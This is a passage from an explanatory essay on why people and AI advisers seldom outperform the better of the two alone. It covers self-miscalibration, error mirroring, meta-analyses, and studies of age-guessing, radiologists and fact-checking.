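# Misjudging oneself and copying the AI: why people and AI systems often fail to do better together

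## What it means for a person and an AI to do better together

Human–AI complementarity occurs when a person and an AI system make more accurate decisions together than the better of the two would alone. It is possible because people and AI systems tend to make different mistakes. A radiologist can talk to the patient, for example, while a model that reads scans has learned from a very large number of earlier cases. If each could correct the other's errors, the pair would make fewer than either would alone. Researchers have looked for complementarity in medical diagnosis, fake-review detection, image classification, house-price estimation and many other tasks. In most of their experiments, the AI gives advice and the person makes the final decision.

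Complementarity is easily confused with augmentation, a weaker result in which a person does better with the AI's help than without it. Augmentation is much easier to achieve. Someone who would score 65% alone can gain five points just by copying every answer from an AI that scores 70%. For complementarity, the pair would have to score above 70%.

People misjudge how good their own judgement is, so they sometimes keep answers they should give up, or the reverse. They also tend to repeat an AI's mistakes once they have seen its answer. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, name both habits among the reasons why complementarity so seldom appears in experiments.

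### One hundred questions

Suppose a person and an AI each answer the same 100 questions without seeing the other's answers. Both are right on 50 questions, only the AI on 20, only the person on 15, and neither on 15. The AI therefore scores 70 and the person 65.

The opportunity is the share of items that the person gets right and the AI gets wrong, here 15%. The risk is the share that the AI gets right and the person gets wrong, here 20%. Both measures come from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). Adding the opportunity to the AI's own score gives the oracle ceiling of 85, the highest score possible from choosing between the person's answer and the AI's on each item. Nobody can reach it in practice, because that would mean picking the correct answer whenever either has given one, which requires already knowing the answers.

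Routing means using a rule to choose, for each item, between the person's answer and the AI's. A computer can apply the rule after both have answered. A person also routes, less formally, when deciding when to follow the AI's advice.

How the person chooses between their own answer and the AI's affects the score only on the 35 questions where exactly one of them is right, since both are right on 50 others and both are wrong on the remaining 15. The pair scores 50 plus the number of those 35 on which the person chooses correctly, so it beats the AI only if that number is more than 20, or 57%. Always deferring to the AI gives 70, always keeping one's own answer gives 65, and tossing a coin gives 67.5 on average. A person who chooses correctly on 19 of the 35 does better than the coin, but the pair's score of 69 is still below the AI's.

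When a person and an AI disagree, the person can err by following the AI when it is wrong (over-reliance) or by overruling or ignoring it when it is right (under-reliance). Someone who always defers over-relies on all 15 questions where they knew better but never under-relies, while someone who never defers misses all 20 of the AI's useful corrections. A final score combines the two errors, so a good experiment counts them separately.

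### Knowing when one is right

To settle disagreements well, a person needs some sense of which of their own answers are likely to be right. Confidence in one answer ("I am 80% sure this review is fake") differs from an estimate of overall ability ("I probably got about 65 of these 100"), and people can be good at one and poor at the other. Someone might know that they score exactly 65 out of 100 and the AI 70, but have no idea which 35 answers they got wrong. Their best option is then to defer to the AI every time, which gives them a score of 70 but loses the 15 answers that only they had right.

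Psychologists measure confidence in single answers in several ways. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often answers are right. With perfect calibration, answers given with 75% confidence are correct 75% of the time. Net confidence is average confidence minus average accuracy, so a positive figure means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence. Net confidence can be zero even when calibration is poor, because overconfidence on hard questions can cancel out underconfidence on easy ones. Discrimination is how well confidence separates a source's right answers from its wrong ones, and it can be poor even when calibration is good.

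Two hypothetical people, Anna and Ben, show why the difference matters. Both score 65 on the hundred questions and know that the AI is right 70% of the time. Anna states 65% confidence in every answer, so her calibration is perfect and her net confidence is zero. But because her confidence is the same on every question, it can't help her decide when to use the AI's answer instead of her own. If she goes with whichever source seems more reliable, she always picks the AI and scores 70.

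Ben states 95% confidence in each answer he has right and 80% in each he has wrong. His average confidence is almost 90%, but he gets only 65% right, so he is overconfident by about 25 points. When he decides for himself, he keeps every answer, because he is always more than 70% confident and the AI is at 70%. He therefore stays at 65%. Yet his discrimination is perfect. A colleague who knew his habits could keep the answers he gave with 95% confidence, use the AI's for the rest, and reach the ceiling of 85%. Correcting Ben's overconfidence would let him do this himself, but it would not help Anna, who is not overconfident. Real people fall somewhere between the two, and when a remedy improves calibration, it is worth checking whether it also improves discrimination.

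### Copying the AI's mistakes

So far we have treated the person's answers as fixed. In most real use, though, people see the AI's answer before committing to their own, and it changes what they think. Error mirroring happens when a person who has seen the AI's output gives the AI's wrong answer more often than they would have unaided.

Now suppose the person adopts the AI's answer on 10 of the 15 questions that only they got right, and on 10 of the 20 that only the AI got right. They lose 10 correct answers and gain 10, so they score the same as they would have alone.

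| | Answers given alone | After seeing the AI's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 60 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 10 |
| Only the person right | 15 | 5 |
| Neither right | 15 | 25 |
| Person's score | 65 | 65 |
| AI's score | 70 | 70 |
| Oracle ceiling | 85 | 75 |
| Error correlation | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| Needed to beat the AI | more than 20 of 35 (57%) | more than 10 of 15 (67%) |

Anyone who looked only at the person's score would conclude that the AI had no effect. But on the 30 questions that the AI got wrong, the person used to be right on half and is now right on a sixth. (Shi and colleagues found the same pattern, in a milder form, among people who rated AI behaviour with AI help.)

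Error correlation is the degree to which the person and the AI are wrong on the same items. The usual measure for right-or-wrong answers is the phi coefficient, which is 0 when one source's errors don't help predict the other's and 1 when both fail on exactly the same items. Its numerator is the number of items both got right times the number both got wrong, minus the number only the person got right times the number only the AI got right. Its denominator is the square root of the product of four totals (each source's right answers and wrong answers). For the independent answers, this gives (50 × 15 − 20 × 15) / √(70 × 30 × 65 × 35), or about 0.21. After the copying, the numerator becomes 60 × 25 − 10 × 5, the denominator stays the same, and the result is about 0.66.

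A high error correlation does not prove that people copied the AI, since both tend to get hard questions wrong. To show mirroring, an experimenter has to know what people would have answered without the AI, either by asking the same people beforehand or by using a comparison group.

Misjudging oneself leaves the person's 15 correct answers intact, so a better routing rule or better self-knowledge could still pick them out. Mirroring the AI, however, eliminates ten of those answers, and no rule for choosing between the person and the AI can recover them unless somebody wrote them down before the AI's answer appeared.

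### Where different mistakes come from

A person and an AI can do better together than either would alone only if they get different items wrong. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) traces such differences to two causes. One is information asymmetry, where the person or the AI has facts that the other lacks, such as what a patient said in the consulting room. The other is capability asymmetry, where both have the same facts but process them differently.

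They also divide what a pair could gain into two parts. The inherent potential is the improvement available from choosing the better of the two existing answers. When the AI is the stronger member and answers are simply right or wrong, this equals the opportunity. The collaborative potential is the further improvement that would require an answer neither had given. In their example, a radiologist suspects a malignant cancer and an AI reports no cancer. By learning which regions of the scan drove the AI's output and combining that with the patient's history, the radiologist might reach the correct diagnosis, a benign growth. In the hundred questions above, the 15 that both got wrong are collaborative potential. The oracle ceiling therefore limits only what the pair can achieve by choosing between their answers, and discussion might achieve more.

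Hemmer and colleagues tested each cause with an experiment. For information asymmetry, they asked 101 people to estimate the prices of 15 houses, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The AI used each house's address, size and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. One group of participants had the same information, and the other also saw a photograph of the house. The AI's estimates were off by $163,080 on average. People without the photograph were off by $251,282 alone and $160,095 with the AI, which was not a statistically reliable improvement on the AI alone. People with the photograph were off by $200,510 alone and $148,009 with the AI, which was a reliable improvement. They were far less accurate alone than the AI, so a weaker partner can help if it has information the stronger one lacks. But they realised only 45% of the inherent potential, compared with 34% in the group without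 the photograph.

I think the experiment on capability asymmetry is more telling, because it held the AI's accuracy fixed. In it, 144 people classified 15 distorted pictures with the help of one of two models, each of which got about 27% of the pictures wrong. Hemmer and colleagues had trained one of the models to do well on pictures that people find hard. People alone were wrong about 30% of the time. Their error rate was 24.7% with the ordinary model and 14.6% with the specially trained one. The opportunity was 6.4% of items with the ordinary model and 24.8% with the specially trained one, so the main difference was which pictures the models got wrong.

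People's own correct answers made up for about 22 points of the specially trained model's errors, but they lost roughly 10 points on pictures the model had right. The test was also a favourable one. The experimenters picked the 15 pictures so that the two models would tie, and anyone who can make out a dog in a distorted picture can see that the label "airplane" is wrong. Much advice from AI systems is harder to check.

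### How often pairs succeed

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues compared them using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, the combinations did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

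That average combines very different results: g was −0.27 for decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, and 0.19 for creation tasks, such as writing text or making images. The creation estimate rests on only 34 effect sizes, and the true effect could easily be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered more. When people outperformed the AI, the pair did better than either alone (g = 0.46), and when the AI outperformed people, the pair did much worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

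Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same procedure and an equally accurate AI on several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves. This is a plausible hypothesis, but the meta-analysis did not test it, because it did not measure people's self-judgement. If it is correct, the people who most need an AI's help would also be the least able to benefit from it.

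Two popular remedies, showing people the AI's confidence and showing them an explanation of its answer, made no reliable difference on average. The average effect of −0.23 is also not a forecast for any particular tool, because chance sampling can't explain 98% of the variation between results.

A larger update found the same overall pattern with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), and the combinations again did worse than the better member alone (g = −0.35). Leaving out the outlying experiments reduced the loss to −0.20. These results do not support a hint in the original data that better AI systems might remove the loss. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023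 taken alone showed no overall effect in either direction. In the update, results were better where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although other features of those experiments might explain that.

AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the update, and humans audited the finished system on only 30 papers at each stage. A bigger limitation is that only 54 of the update's 451 experiments had tested the AI alone. The rest can be used to measure augmentation but not complementarity.

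The same gap appears in medicine. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most reported benefits for human–AI teams and that they defined effectiveness inconsistently. Reviews that do compare teams with the AI alone report less favourable results. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten usable studies, and in those that tested the AI alone, clinicians with a language model did not always beat it. An analysis of 52 clinical studies, whose abstract appears in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, likewise found that AI can help clinicians but that full complementarity is rare. Clinicians in that analysis gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they made a judgement first. Having people answer first, in the hope of preventing mirroring, protects their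 independent answers but may also make the AI's advice less useful to them.

People still have something to add. Complementarity is common when a statistical procedure combines judgements that people and AI systems made separately. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI systems beat both doctors and AI systems alone, because the people and the AI systems made different errors. Problems seem to arise when a person has to combine the judgements.

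Experimenters may also have given people little chance to learn how to work well with an AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the original meta-analysis. The typical study ran for one session of about 30 trials, with no practice, and never told participants whether they had been right. Only ten studies gave such feedback. When people had explanations of the AI's answers but no feedback, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people had both, the pair tended to do better (g = 0.30), though this estimate is based on 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero. No study varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. I still think it is a reason not to treat the average as a fixed fact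 about people.

### Whether it is the right yardstick

Ferrario and colleagues dispute that a useful system should have to achieve complementarity, meaning that the person and the AI together beat the better of the two. They object that the test is relative, so a bad judge and a bad model can pass it by being slightly less bad together. Applying it requires the correct answers, so it can't guide a decision as it is being made. It measures only accuracy, leaving out fairness, accountability and robustness, and it ignores how large the gain is and what it takes to achieve it. They imagine a forensic examiner who nearly always agrees with a voice-recognition tool. Each extra round of checking improves accuracy slightly but delays hearings and adds to the backlog. Complementarity would also be impossible with an AI that never erred, even though a person who simply deferred to it would be part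 of a perfectly reliable process.

In reply, they keep the measure but claim less for it. A record of complementarity is evidence that a way of working is reliable, alongside evidence about validation, training and oversight, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. They also propose subtracting from the gain a penalty for the resources cooperation uses, such as time, at a rate each institution sets. Under their formula, a hospital that wanted at least one extra correct answer per hour of checking would reject a two-point gain on 100 cases, or two extra correct answers, if the checking took three hours.

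In some settings, augmentation is the better measure. Vaccaro and colleagues mention cases where law, ethics or safety rules out leaving the decision to a machine, and others where a person might catch rare but very serious errors that don't show up in an average score. If a doctor must make the decision anyway, it makes sense to ask whether the AI improves the doctor's performance.

I think the objection is right that complementarity shouldn't be the target for every system, but it doesn't undermine complementarity as a measure of what the person contributes to accuracy. In the hundred questions, a person who deferred to the AI every time would go from 65 correct answers to 70 and pass the test of augmentation without making a single judgement. Only a comparison with the AI working alone, which would also get 70, shows that the person added nothing to its accuracy.

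## Guessing ages from photographs: who gains from AI advice

If people lose good answers because they misjudge themselves, those who judge themselves accurately should gain more from an AI's advice. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* by asking people to decide from a photograph of a face whether the person was over 21. They registered their plan in advance, and *Management Science* published the study in 2026.

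### The task and the measures

The 732 participants, all living in the United States, each saw 160 photographs and used a slider to give the probability that the person in each one was over 21. Half the people pictured were 16 to 19 and half were 23 to 26. Participants never found out whether they had been right. They could win $5 on one randomly chosen picture, and the scoring rule gave them the best chance of winning if they reported what they really believed.

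The pictures came in eight blocks of 20. A control group of 239 people worked alone throughout, while the other 493 saw an AI's estimate next to the photograph in four of the blocks. The AI was an existing model that estimates ages from faces. The experimenters told participants that it was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best, and that its probabilities were calibrated. To make the claim about calibration true, they chose the final 160 pictures partly for how well the AI's estimates matched the facts. After two pilot studies, they also dropped pictures that almost everyone or hardly anyone got right. Participants therefore had an accurate description of the AI, which people using AI at work often lack.

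The slider answers supply all three measures of a person. Let B be the probability someone gives that a face is over 21, and let S be the truth, 1 for over 21 and 0 for under. The answer counts as right (R = 1) if B falls on the correct side of 50%, wrong (R = 0) if it falls on the other side, and half right if it is exactly 50%. Confidence, K, is the probability the person gives to whichever answer they favour, so it is the larger of B and 1 − B. Then:

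- ability is A = average of R
- net confidence is N = average of K − average of R
- calibration is C = −|N|

Suppose someone gives a 25-year-old a 90% chance of being over 21 and a 24-year-old a 30% chance. The first answer is right, with 90% confidence. The second is wrong, with 70% confidence that the person is not over 21. Accuracy is 50% and average confidence is 80%, so net confidence is +30 points and calibration is −30, where zero is the best possible score.

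This score is a looser measure than full calibration because only the two averages have to match. It also doesn't measure discrimination, so Anna from the earlier example would get a perfect score of zero.

### Why the traits and the gains came from different pictures

Caplin and colleagues measured ability and calibration on the 80 pictures that everyone judged alone, and measured the effect of the AI on the other 80. They had to measure ability and calibration without the AI because advice changes both accuracy and confidence. Using separate pictures also helps keep luck from distorting the link between ability and gains. A score on a limited number of pictures is partly chance, so a person who has an unlucky run alone will look less able than they are. If that run were also the baseline for measuring the AI's effect, the person's gain would look larger than it was. Low ability would then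 appear to go with large gains even if the AI helped everyone equally.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, showed how large this illusion can be. They asked whether radiologists who made bigger errors alone gained more from an AI. They found a strong relationship, with a coefficient of 0.36, when they measured errors and gains on the same patients, but could not distinguish it from zero when they used separate patients.

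In the age experiment, the control group provides the missing half of the comparison. It judged the same 80 pictures without the AI, so the difference between the groups, among people with similar traits, estimates what the advice did. Caplin and colleagues put this into one equation:

Y = α₀ + α₁A + α₂C + β₀T + β₁AT + β₂CT + ε

Y is a person's accuracy on the second set of pictures, T is 1 for people who had the AI and 0 for the control group, and ε is what the equation leaves unexplained. The most important coefficient here is β₂, the extra benefit from the AI associated with a better calibration score among people of equal ability.

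### Who gained

People working alone were right 65.5% of the time. Of these people, 79.5% were overconfident, and on average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 percentage points. Their average confidence in their own answers was therefore about 76%, which would have been appropriate for the AI's answers, since the AI was right about 76% of the time on the same pictures.

With the AI's help, people's accuracy rose by 6.9 points, to a little over 72%. This is augmentation without complementarity, because the AI alone scored about four points higher. The AI outperformed 94% of people working alone, and 68% of those who had its help did worse than they would have done by copying it. The other 32% probably include some who were lucky, because each person's score rests on only 80 pictures. Few participants tried copying the AI. Answers given with its help were within a percentage point of its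 figure 6% of the time, compared with 2% for answers given without it, which matched by coincidence.

The gains varied with both traits. People one standard deviation more able gained 2.2 points less from the AI, among those with equal calibration scores. People with a calibration score one standard deviation better gained about 1.4 points more, among those of equal ability (standard error 0.54). That is a fifth of the average gain. The equation then gives these predicted gains, in percentage points, for people one standard deviation above or below average on each trait:

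| | Poorly calibrated | Well calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 7.0 | 9.7 |
| High ability | 2.7 | 5.4 |

The table gives predictions for four hypothetical people, so it doesn't show how many participants resembled each of them. Still, the pattern makes sense, because the person in the top right corner has the most to learn from the AI and knows it, while the person in the bottom left has less to gain and misjudges their own accuracy.

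The calibration score might reflect differences in ability that 80 pictures failed to measure. If so, it should also predict accuracy in the control group, but its coefficient there was only 0.19, well within the range of chance. Caplin and colleagues also split the 80 pictures at random into two halves and used one half to correct for measurement error in the other, repeating this 10,000 times. With this correction, the extra gain from calibration rose to 1.8 points. The gain also remained when they replaced accuracy with how well people's probabilities ranked the faces, and the simple confidence gap with a fitted curve. Adding a test of abstract reasoning to the original equation made almost no difference.

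### Where the AI helped and where it hurt

The average gain of 6.9 points combines a gain on pictures the AI got right with a larger loss on pictures it got wrong. According to the online appendix, the AI's advice raised accuracy by 13.6 points on pictures it got right, from about 70% to 84%, and lowered accuracy by 17.4 points on pictures it got wrong, from about 53% to 36%. There were only two possible answers, so every additional mistake on those pictures repeated the AI's mistake. The loss is direct evidence of error mirroring because people were randomly assigned to see the AI's advice or not, and the control group therefore shows what they would have answered without it.

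Combining those figures with the AI's accuracy gives the following picture for a participant of average ability and confidence, per 100 photographs.

| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 53.3 | 63.7 |
| Only the AI right | 22.9 | 12.5 |
| Only the person right | 12.6 | 8.5 |
| Neither right | 11.1 | 15.3 |
| Person's score | 66.0 | 72.2 |
| AI's score | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Oracle ceiling | 88.9 | 84.7 |
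| Error correlation | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The person gains about ten correct answers and loses about four. The opportunity shrinks by a third, and the error correlation triples. Even so, people working alone had useful knowledge. Choosing perfectly between their answers and the AI's would have scored almost 89%, far above what either achieved.

People who are too sure of themselves will overrule the AI when it is right (under-reliance), while people who are too unsure will follow it when it is wrong (over-reliance). On pictures the AI had right, people one standard deviation higher in net confidence gained 2.5 points less from its advice (standard error 0.75). On pictures it had wrong, they lost 1.9 points less (standard error 1.34).

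The evidence for the first harm is much better than for the second. The AI was wrong on fewer than a quarter of the pictures, and the true effect behind the 1.9-point estimate could easily be zero. Many of the less confident people must still have been overconfident, since four in five participants were. Caplin and colleagues estimated the effects of overconfidence and underconfidence separately and found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.34), but they had so few underconfident participants that the test had little chance of detecting one.

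That shortage also affects how to read the main result. For an overconfident person, the calibration score is accuracy minus average confidence, so among overconfident people of equal accuracy, a better score is the same as lower confidence. Lower confidence helps when the AI is right three times out of four. Weighting the two effects by how often the AI was right and wrong gives a gain of about 1.5 points for a standard deviation less net confidence, close to the 1.4 points attributed to calibration. The experiment gives good evidence that overconfident people waste good advice, but much weaker evidence that knowing one's own accuracy is better than simply being modest.

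### Would better self-knowledge reduce inequality?

Since the AI helped weaker participants more, it also brought people's scores closer together. Caplin and colleagues measured this with the interquartile range, the gap between the scores a quarter and three quarters of the way up the ranking. The AI reduced it by 34%, from 5.84 points to 3.86. The researchers then calculated what the range would be if everyone's average confidence exactly matched their accuracy. It would hardly change without the AI, at 5.80 points, but would fall to 2.30 with it, 61% below the original 5.84.

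The reason is that the weakest participants, who had the most to gain, also tended to be the worst calibrated. This is partly arithmetic. If two people are both 76% confident but one scores 60% and the other 72%, the weaker one is overconfident by 16 points and the stronger one by 4. But it still affects how they use advice, because the weaker person has more reason to defer and is no more inclined to do so.

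The calculation sets every person's confidence gap to zero in the fitted equation and predicts new scores. Nobody in the experiment became better calibrated, so the calculation assumes that calibration causes the larger gains, that each point of improvement in calibration has the same effect however large a person's gap is, and that people could become well calibrated without any change in their ability or effort. The ranges describe predicted scores, which vary only with ability and calibration, so people's actual scores would be more spread out.

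INFORMS, the journal's publisher, presents the figures in a news release, *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* (2026), as reductions in the gap between top and bottom performers, although the interquartile range leaves out the top and bottom quarters. I would also be wary of treating a narrower range as the goal. If everyone had copied the AI, the range would have been zero and the average score about four points higher. People could have reached equal scores this way without any self-knowledge, but they would have given up the answers that only they had right.

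### The same question with radiologists

Guessing ages is a quick task for amateurs, and professionals might know their own limits better. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked for the same pattern among 227 radiologists, using public data from an earlier experiment in which they read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. Martin also co-authored the age study, and did the new analysis without registering a plan in advance.

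For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of 15 possible findings, such as a collapsed lung or a fractured rib. Martin counted an answer as right if it fell on the same side of 50% as the average judgement of five expert radiologists. To prevent luck from skewing the results, he calculated each radiologist's ability and calibration score for each patient using only their answers about the other patients.

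Accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it. The gain of 0.52 points is about one additional correct finding for every 13 patients. Among radiologists with equal calibration scores, those one standard deviation more accurate gained 0.685 points less (standard error 0.247). Among equally accurate radiologists, those with a calibration score one standard deviation better gained 0.493 points more (standard error 0.221). Both effects are in the same direction as in the age experiment. The calibration effect is about a third as large in points as it was there, but it is almost as large as the radiologists' average gain.

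Neither trait predicted much by itself. Accuracy alone had a coefficient of −0.339, just short of statistical significance, which fits the finding by Yu and colleagues that unassisted skill is a poor guide to who benefits. Calibration alone had a coefficient of −0.009, practically zero. This is compatible with the joint result because accurate radiologists also tended to have better calibration scores, with an implied correlation of roughly 0.7. A well-calibrated radiologist is therefore usually an accurate one with little room to improve, and the two effects cancel out. A hospital that gave AI tools only to its best-calibrated radiologists could expect no more than an average gain. Calibration helps predict who benefits only among radiologists who are equally accurate.

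The estimate also becomes less certain when Martin divides the data or measures calibration differently.

| Analysis | Calibration coefficient | Standard error | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 227 radiologists | 0.493 | 0.221 | 0.026 |
| Design 1 (159 radiologists) | 0.481 | 0.354 | 0.174 |
| Design 2 (33 radiologists) | 0.153 | 0.149 | 0.302 |
| Design 3 (35 radiologists) | 0.812 | 0.312 | 0.009 |
| Subsample of 140 radiologists | 0.337 | 0.290 | 0.246 |
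| Calibration measured in ten bins | 0.363 | 0.307 | 0.238 |
| Each radiologist weighted equally | 0.501 | 0.260 | 0.054 |

The original experiment had three designs. In the first, radiologists read different patients' X-rays with and without the AI. In the second, they read the same X-rays both ways in separate sessions. In the third, they read each X-ray alone and then again with the AI. Only the third design gives a clear result on its own, but its gain combines the AI's help with the benefit of a second look. The second design avoids that problem and has the smallest coefficient.

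The 140 radiologists come from a list supplied with the code for Yu and colleagues' study, but Martin could not confirm that the list matches their sample exactly. The ten-bin measure groups answers by stated probability and compares each group with how often the experts found the condition. The relationship is weaker with this measure, which is a little awkward because it is closer to calibration in the full sense than the gap between two averages is. Using net confidence instead gives −0.343, with more confident radiologists gaining less, but this could also be chance (p = 0.121).

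These estimates all point in the same direction, and their uncertainty is to be expected with small samples. Some other checks strengthened the result, such as allowing for differences between patients (0.559) or replacing the expert panel's judgement with that of the radiologists' peers (0.671). I read the radiologist data as modest support for the age study. They make it less likely that the pattern is limited to amateurs and photographs, but they could not have established the pattern without the first experiment.

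### Does calibration cause the gain?

In the age experiment, people were randomly assigned to receive the AI's advice, but not to be well or badly calibrated. The same is true of the radiologists. People who know their own accuracy may differ from others in ways that neither study measured, and one of those differences could be the real reason they benefit.

In the INFORMS release, co-author Philip Marx says AI "rewards those who understand when to rely on it." This goes beyond what the experiment measured. Knowing when to rely on an AI requires discrimination, but the calibration score measures only how sure a person is on average. *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making* derives conditions under which a less accurate partner with better discrimination can raise a pair's accuracy, and supports the idea with data on image classification. If people with good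 calibration scores also tend to have good discrimination, their discrimination might explain why they gain more from AI advice.

A talent for collaboration may also explain who gains from AI advice. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people and found that the ability to work with an AI is distinct from the ability to solve problems alone. People who were better at inferring and adapting to others' perspectives did better with an AI, but not when working alone. In the age experiment, the calibration score likewise predicted accuracy with the AI but not without it. Weidmann co-wrote both papers, but the age experiment didn't measure perspective-taking, so it can't show whether the two traits overlap.

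The simplest explanation is that less confident people defer more. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) asked 121 people to predict whether share prices would rise or fall after reading short summaries of company earnings calls, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 23% of the time if their confidence had been above the median and 42% of the time if it had been below. This design let the experimenters see people change their answers, which the age experiment did not. But confidence varied from one answer to the next, so the result doesn't show that generally modest people are better at choosing when to defer.

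Daniel Martin, who co-wrote both the age and the radiologist studies, is more hopeful. He says in the INFORMS release that calibration is a skill that even short training can improve. If so, training might help people gain more from AI. But people can become better calibrated without getting better at telling which of their answers to keep. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely it was that white blood cells in images were cancerous. They practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time and then worked without it. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model. Another saw corrected, more certain probabilities, and a third saw only the AI's yes-or-no answers.

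Only the people who had seen the cautious version became better calibrated. Their calibration error, on a scale where zero is perfect, fell from about 0.06 to 0.04. They improved by making all their judgements less extreme, and became no better than the other groups at telling the cells apart or recognising which images warranted more certainty. The experiment did not test whether they would then make better use of advice. The age experiment suggests that a general drop in confidence would make them more likely to accept an AI's answers, both correct and wrong.

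Such changes in confidence raise a further problem for the age experiment. Participants saw the AI's advice in the second, third, fifth and eighth blocks, so three of the four blocks that measured their unaided traits came after they had first seen it. Someone who paid close attention to the AI might have given less extreme answers later when working alone, and also gained more from its advice. Attention would then produce the link that Caplin and colleagues attribute to calibration. Using only the first block would remove this possibility, but it would leave just 20 pictures for measuring each person's traits.

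A better test would be to change people's confidence at random before giving them an AI, and the income-prediction experiments discussed later are an attempt at something close to this. It would also help to repeat the age experiment with an AI that is worse than most of its users. If modesty alone explains the gains, less confident people should do worse with this AI's advice, because they would abandon more correct answers. If the gains come from knowing one's own accuracy, well-calibrated people should still do better.

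## Fact-checking with AI predictions: overconfidence or distrust of the AI

The age experiment linked overconfidence to smaller gains from AI advice, but people may also give an AI's prediction too little weight because they underrate its accuracy. The remedy depends on the cause. Evidence of the AI's accuracy might help someone who distrusts it, but it would do little for someone who already believes the AI and has too much faith in their own research. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a working paper revised in August 2026, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) separated the two causes in an online fact-checking experiment and found that overconfidence reduced the number of correct answers far more than distrust did.

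### Two routes to the same wrong answer

Suppose that half of all statements are true and a person has to judge one of them. After doing their own research, they estimate a 25% chance that it is true, while an AI estimates 80%. Both estimates are calibrated and rest on separate evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities with new evidence, we can then combine them by multiplying the odds. The person's odds are 1 to 3 and the AI's are 4 to 1, which gives 4 to 3, or a 57% chance that the statement is true, so the best answer is "true".

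An overconfident person might treat their research as pointing to a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. Combining this with the AI's 80% gives odds of 4 to 9, or 31%. A distrustful person might read their own research correctly but treat the AI's 80% as if it were 57%, or odds of 4 to 3, and also end up at 4 to 9. If the statement is true, both people are wrong with the same confidence. The difference between them is easiest to see when one source is uninformative.

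| Own research | AI's prediction | Bayesian | Overconfident person | Distrustful person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 57% | 31% | 31% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 57% |
| 25% | 50% | 25% | 10% | 25% |

The general rule is easier to write with logarithms of odds, or logits, which turn the multiplication into addition. Let s be the probability that the person's own information supports, x the AI's prediction, and φ the share of all statements that are true. If the two sources are independent once the truth is fixed, a Bayesian's answer p satisfies

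logit p = logit s + logit x − logit φ

The last term is there because s and x both already include the base rate, which should count only once. When half of all statements are true, it is zero. To describe people who depart from the rule, economists put a weight on each source:

logit p = c · logit s + b · logit x

Both weights are 1 for a Bayesian. In the example, the overconfident person has c = 2 and the distrustful person has b ≈ 0.2.

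### The experiment

In July 2024, Agarwal and colleagues recruited 1,501 adults in the United States to judge 30 statements each, and that September they recruited another 2,000 to judge 40 each. The statements came from Wikipedia, and about 65% were true. Participants used a slider to give the probability that each statement was true. They could search the web first, and they saw the correct answer afterwards. They earned 35 cents for every correct classification, and more accurate probabilities gave them a better chance of winning $20.

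The predictions came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had no web access in this experiment. The researchers calibrated its probabilities, explained this to participants and tested whether they understood.

People in the first group, who saw the AI's prediction for every statement, were right 73.5% of the time. The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. When the AI's prediction was 50%, which was no help, people were still right 62% of the time. But when it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had followed it. A Bayesian would never do worse than the AI at any prediction, because they could always follow it. People were therefore moving too little towards confident predictions, though these results don't show why.

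### Telling the two causes apart

The slider answers suggest overconfidence. Participants in the first group were wrong about 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false and 16% of those they rated as certainly true. But people could also end up too sure of a wrong answer by ignoring a good AI. To separate the two causes, the researchers needed to know how useful people's own information was, which is hard to observe once they have seen the AI's prediction.

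They estimated it in four steps, using the second group, whose members judged some statements with the AI's prediction and others without it.

1. In the blocks without the AI, the researchers replaced each stated probability with the share of such statements that were actually true. If the statements that people rated at 10% were true 30% of the time, the information behind those ratings was worth 30%. This gives s.
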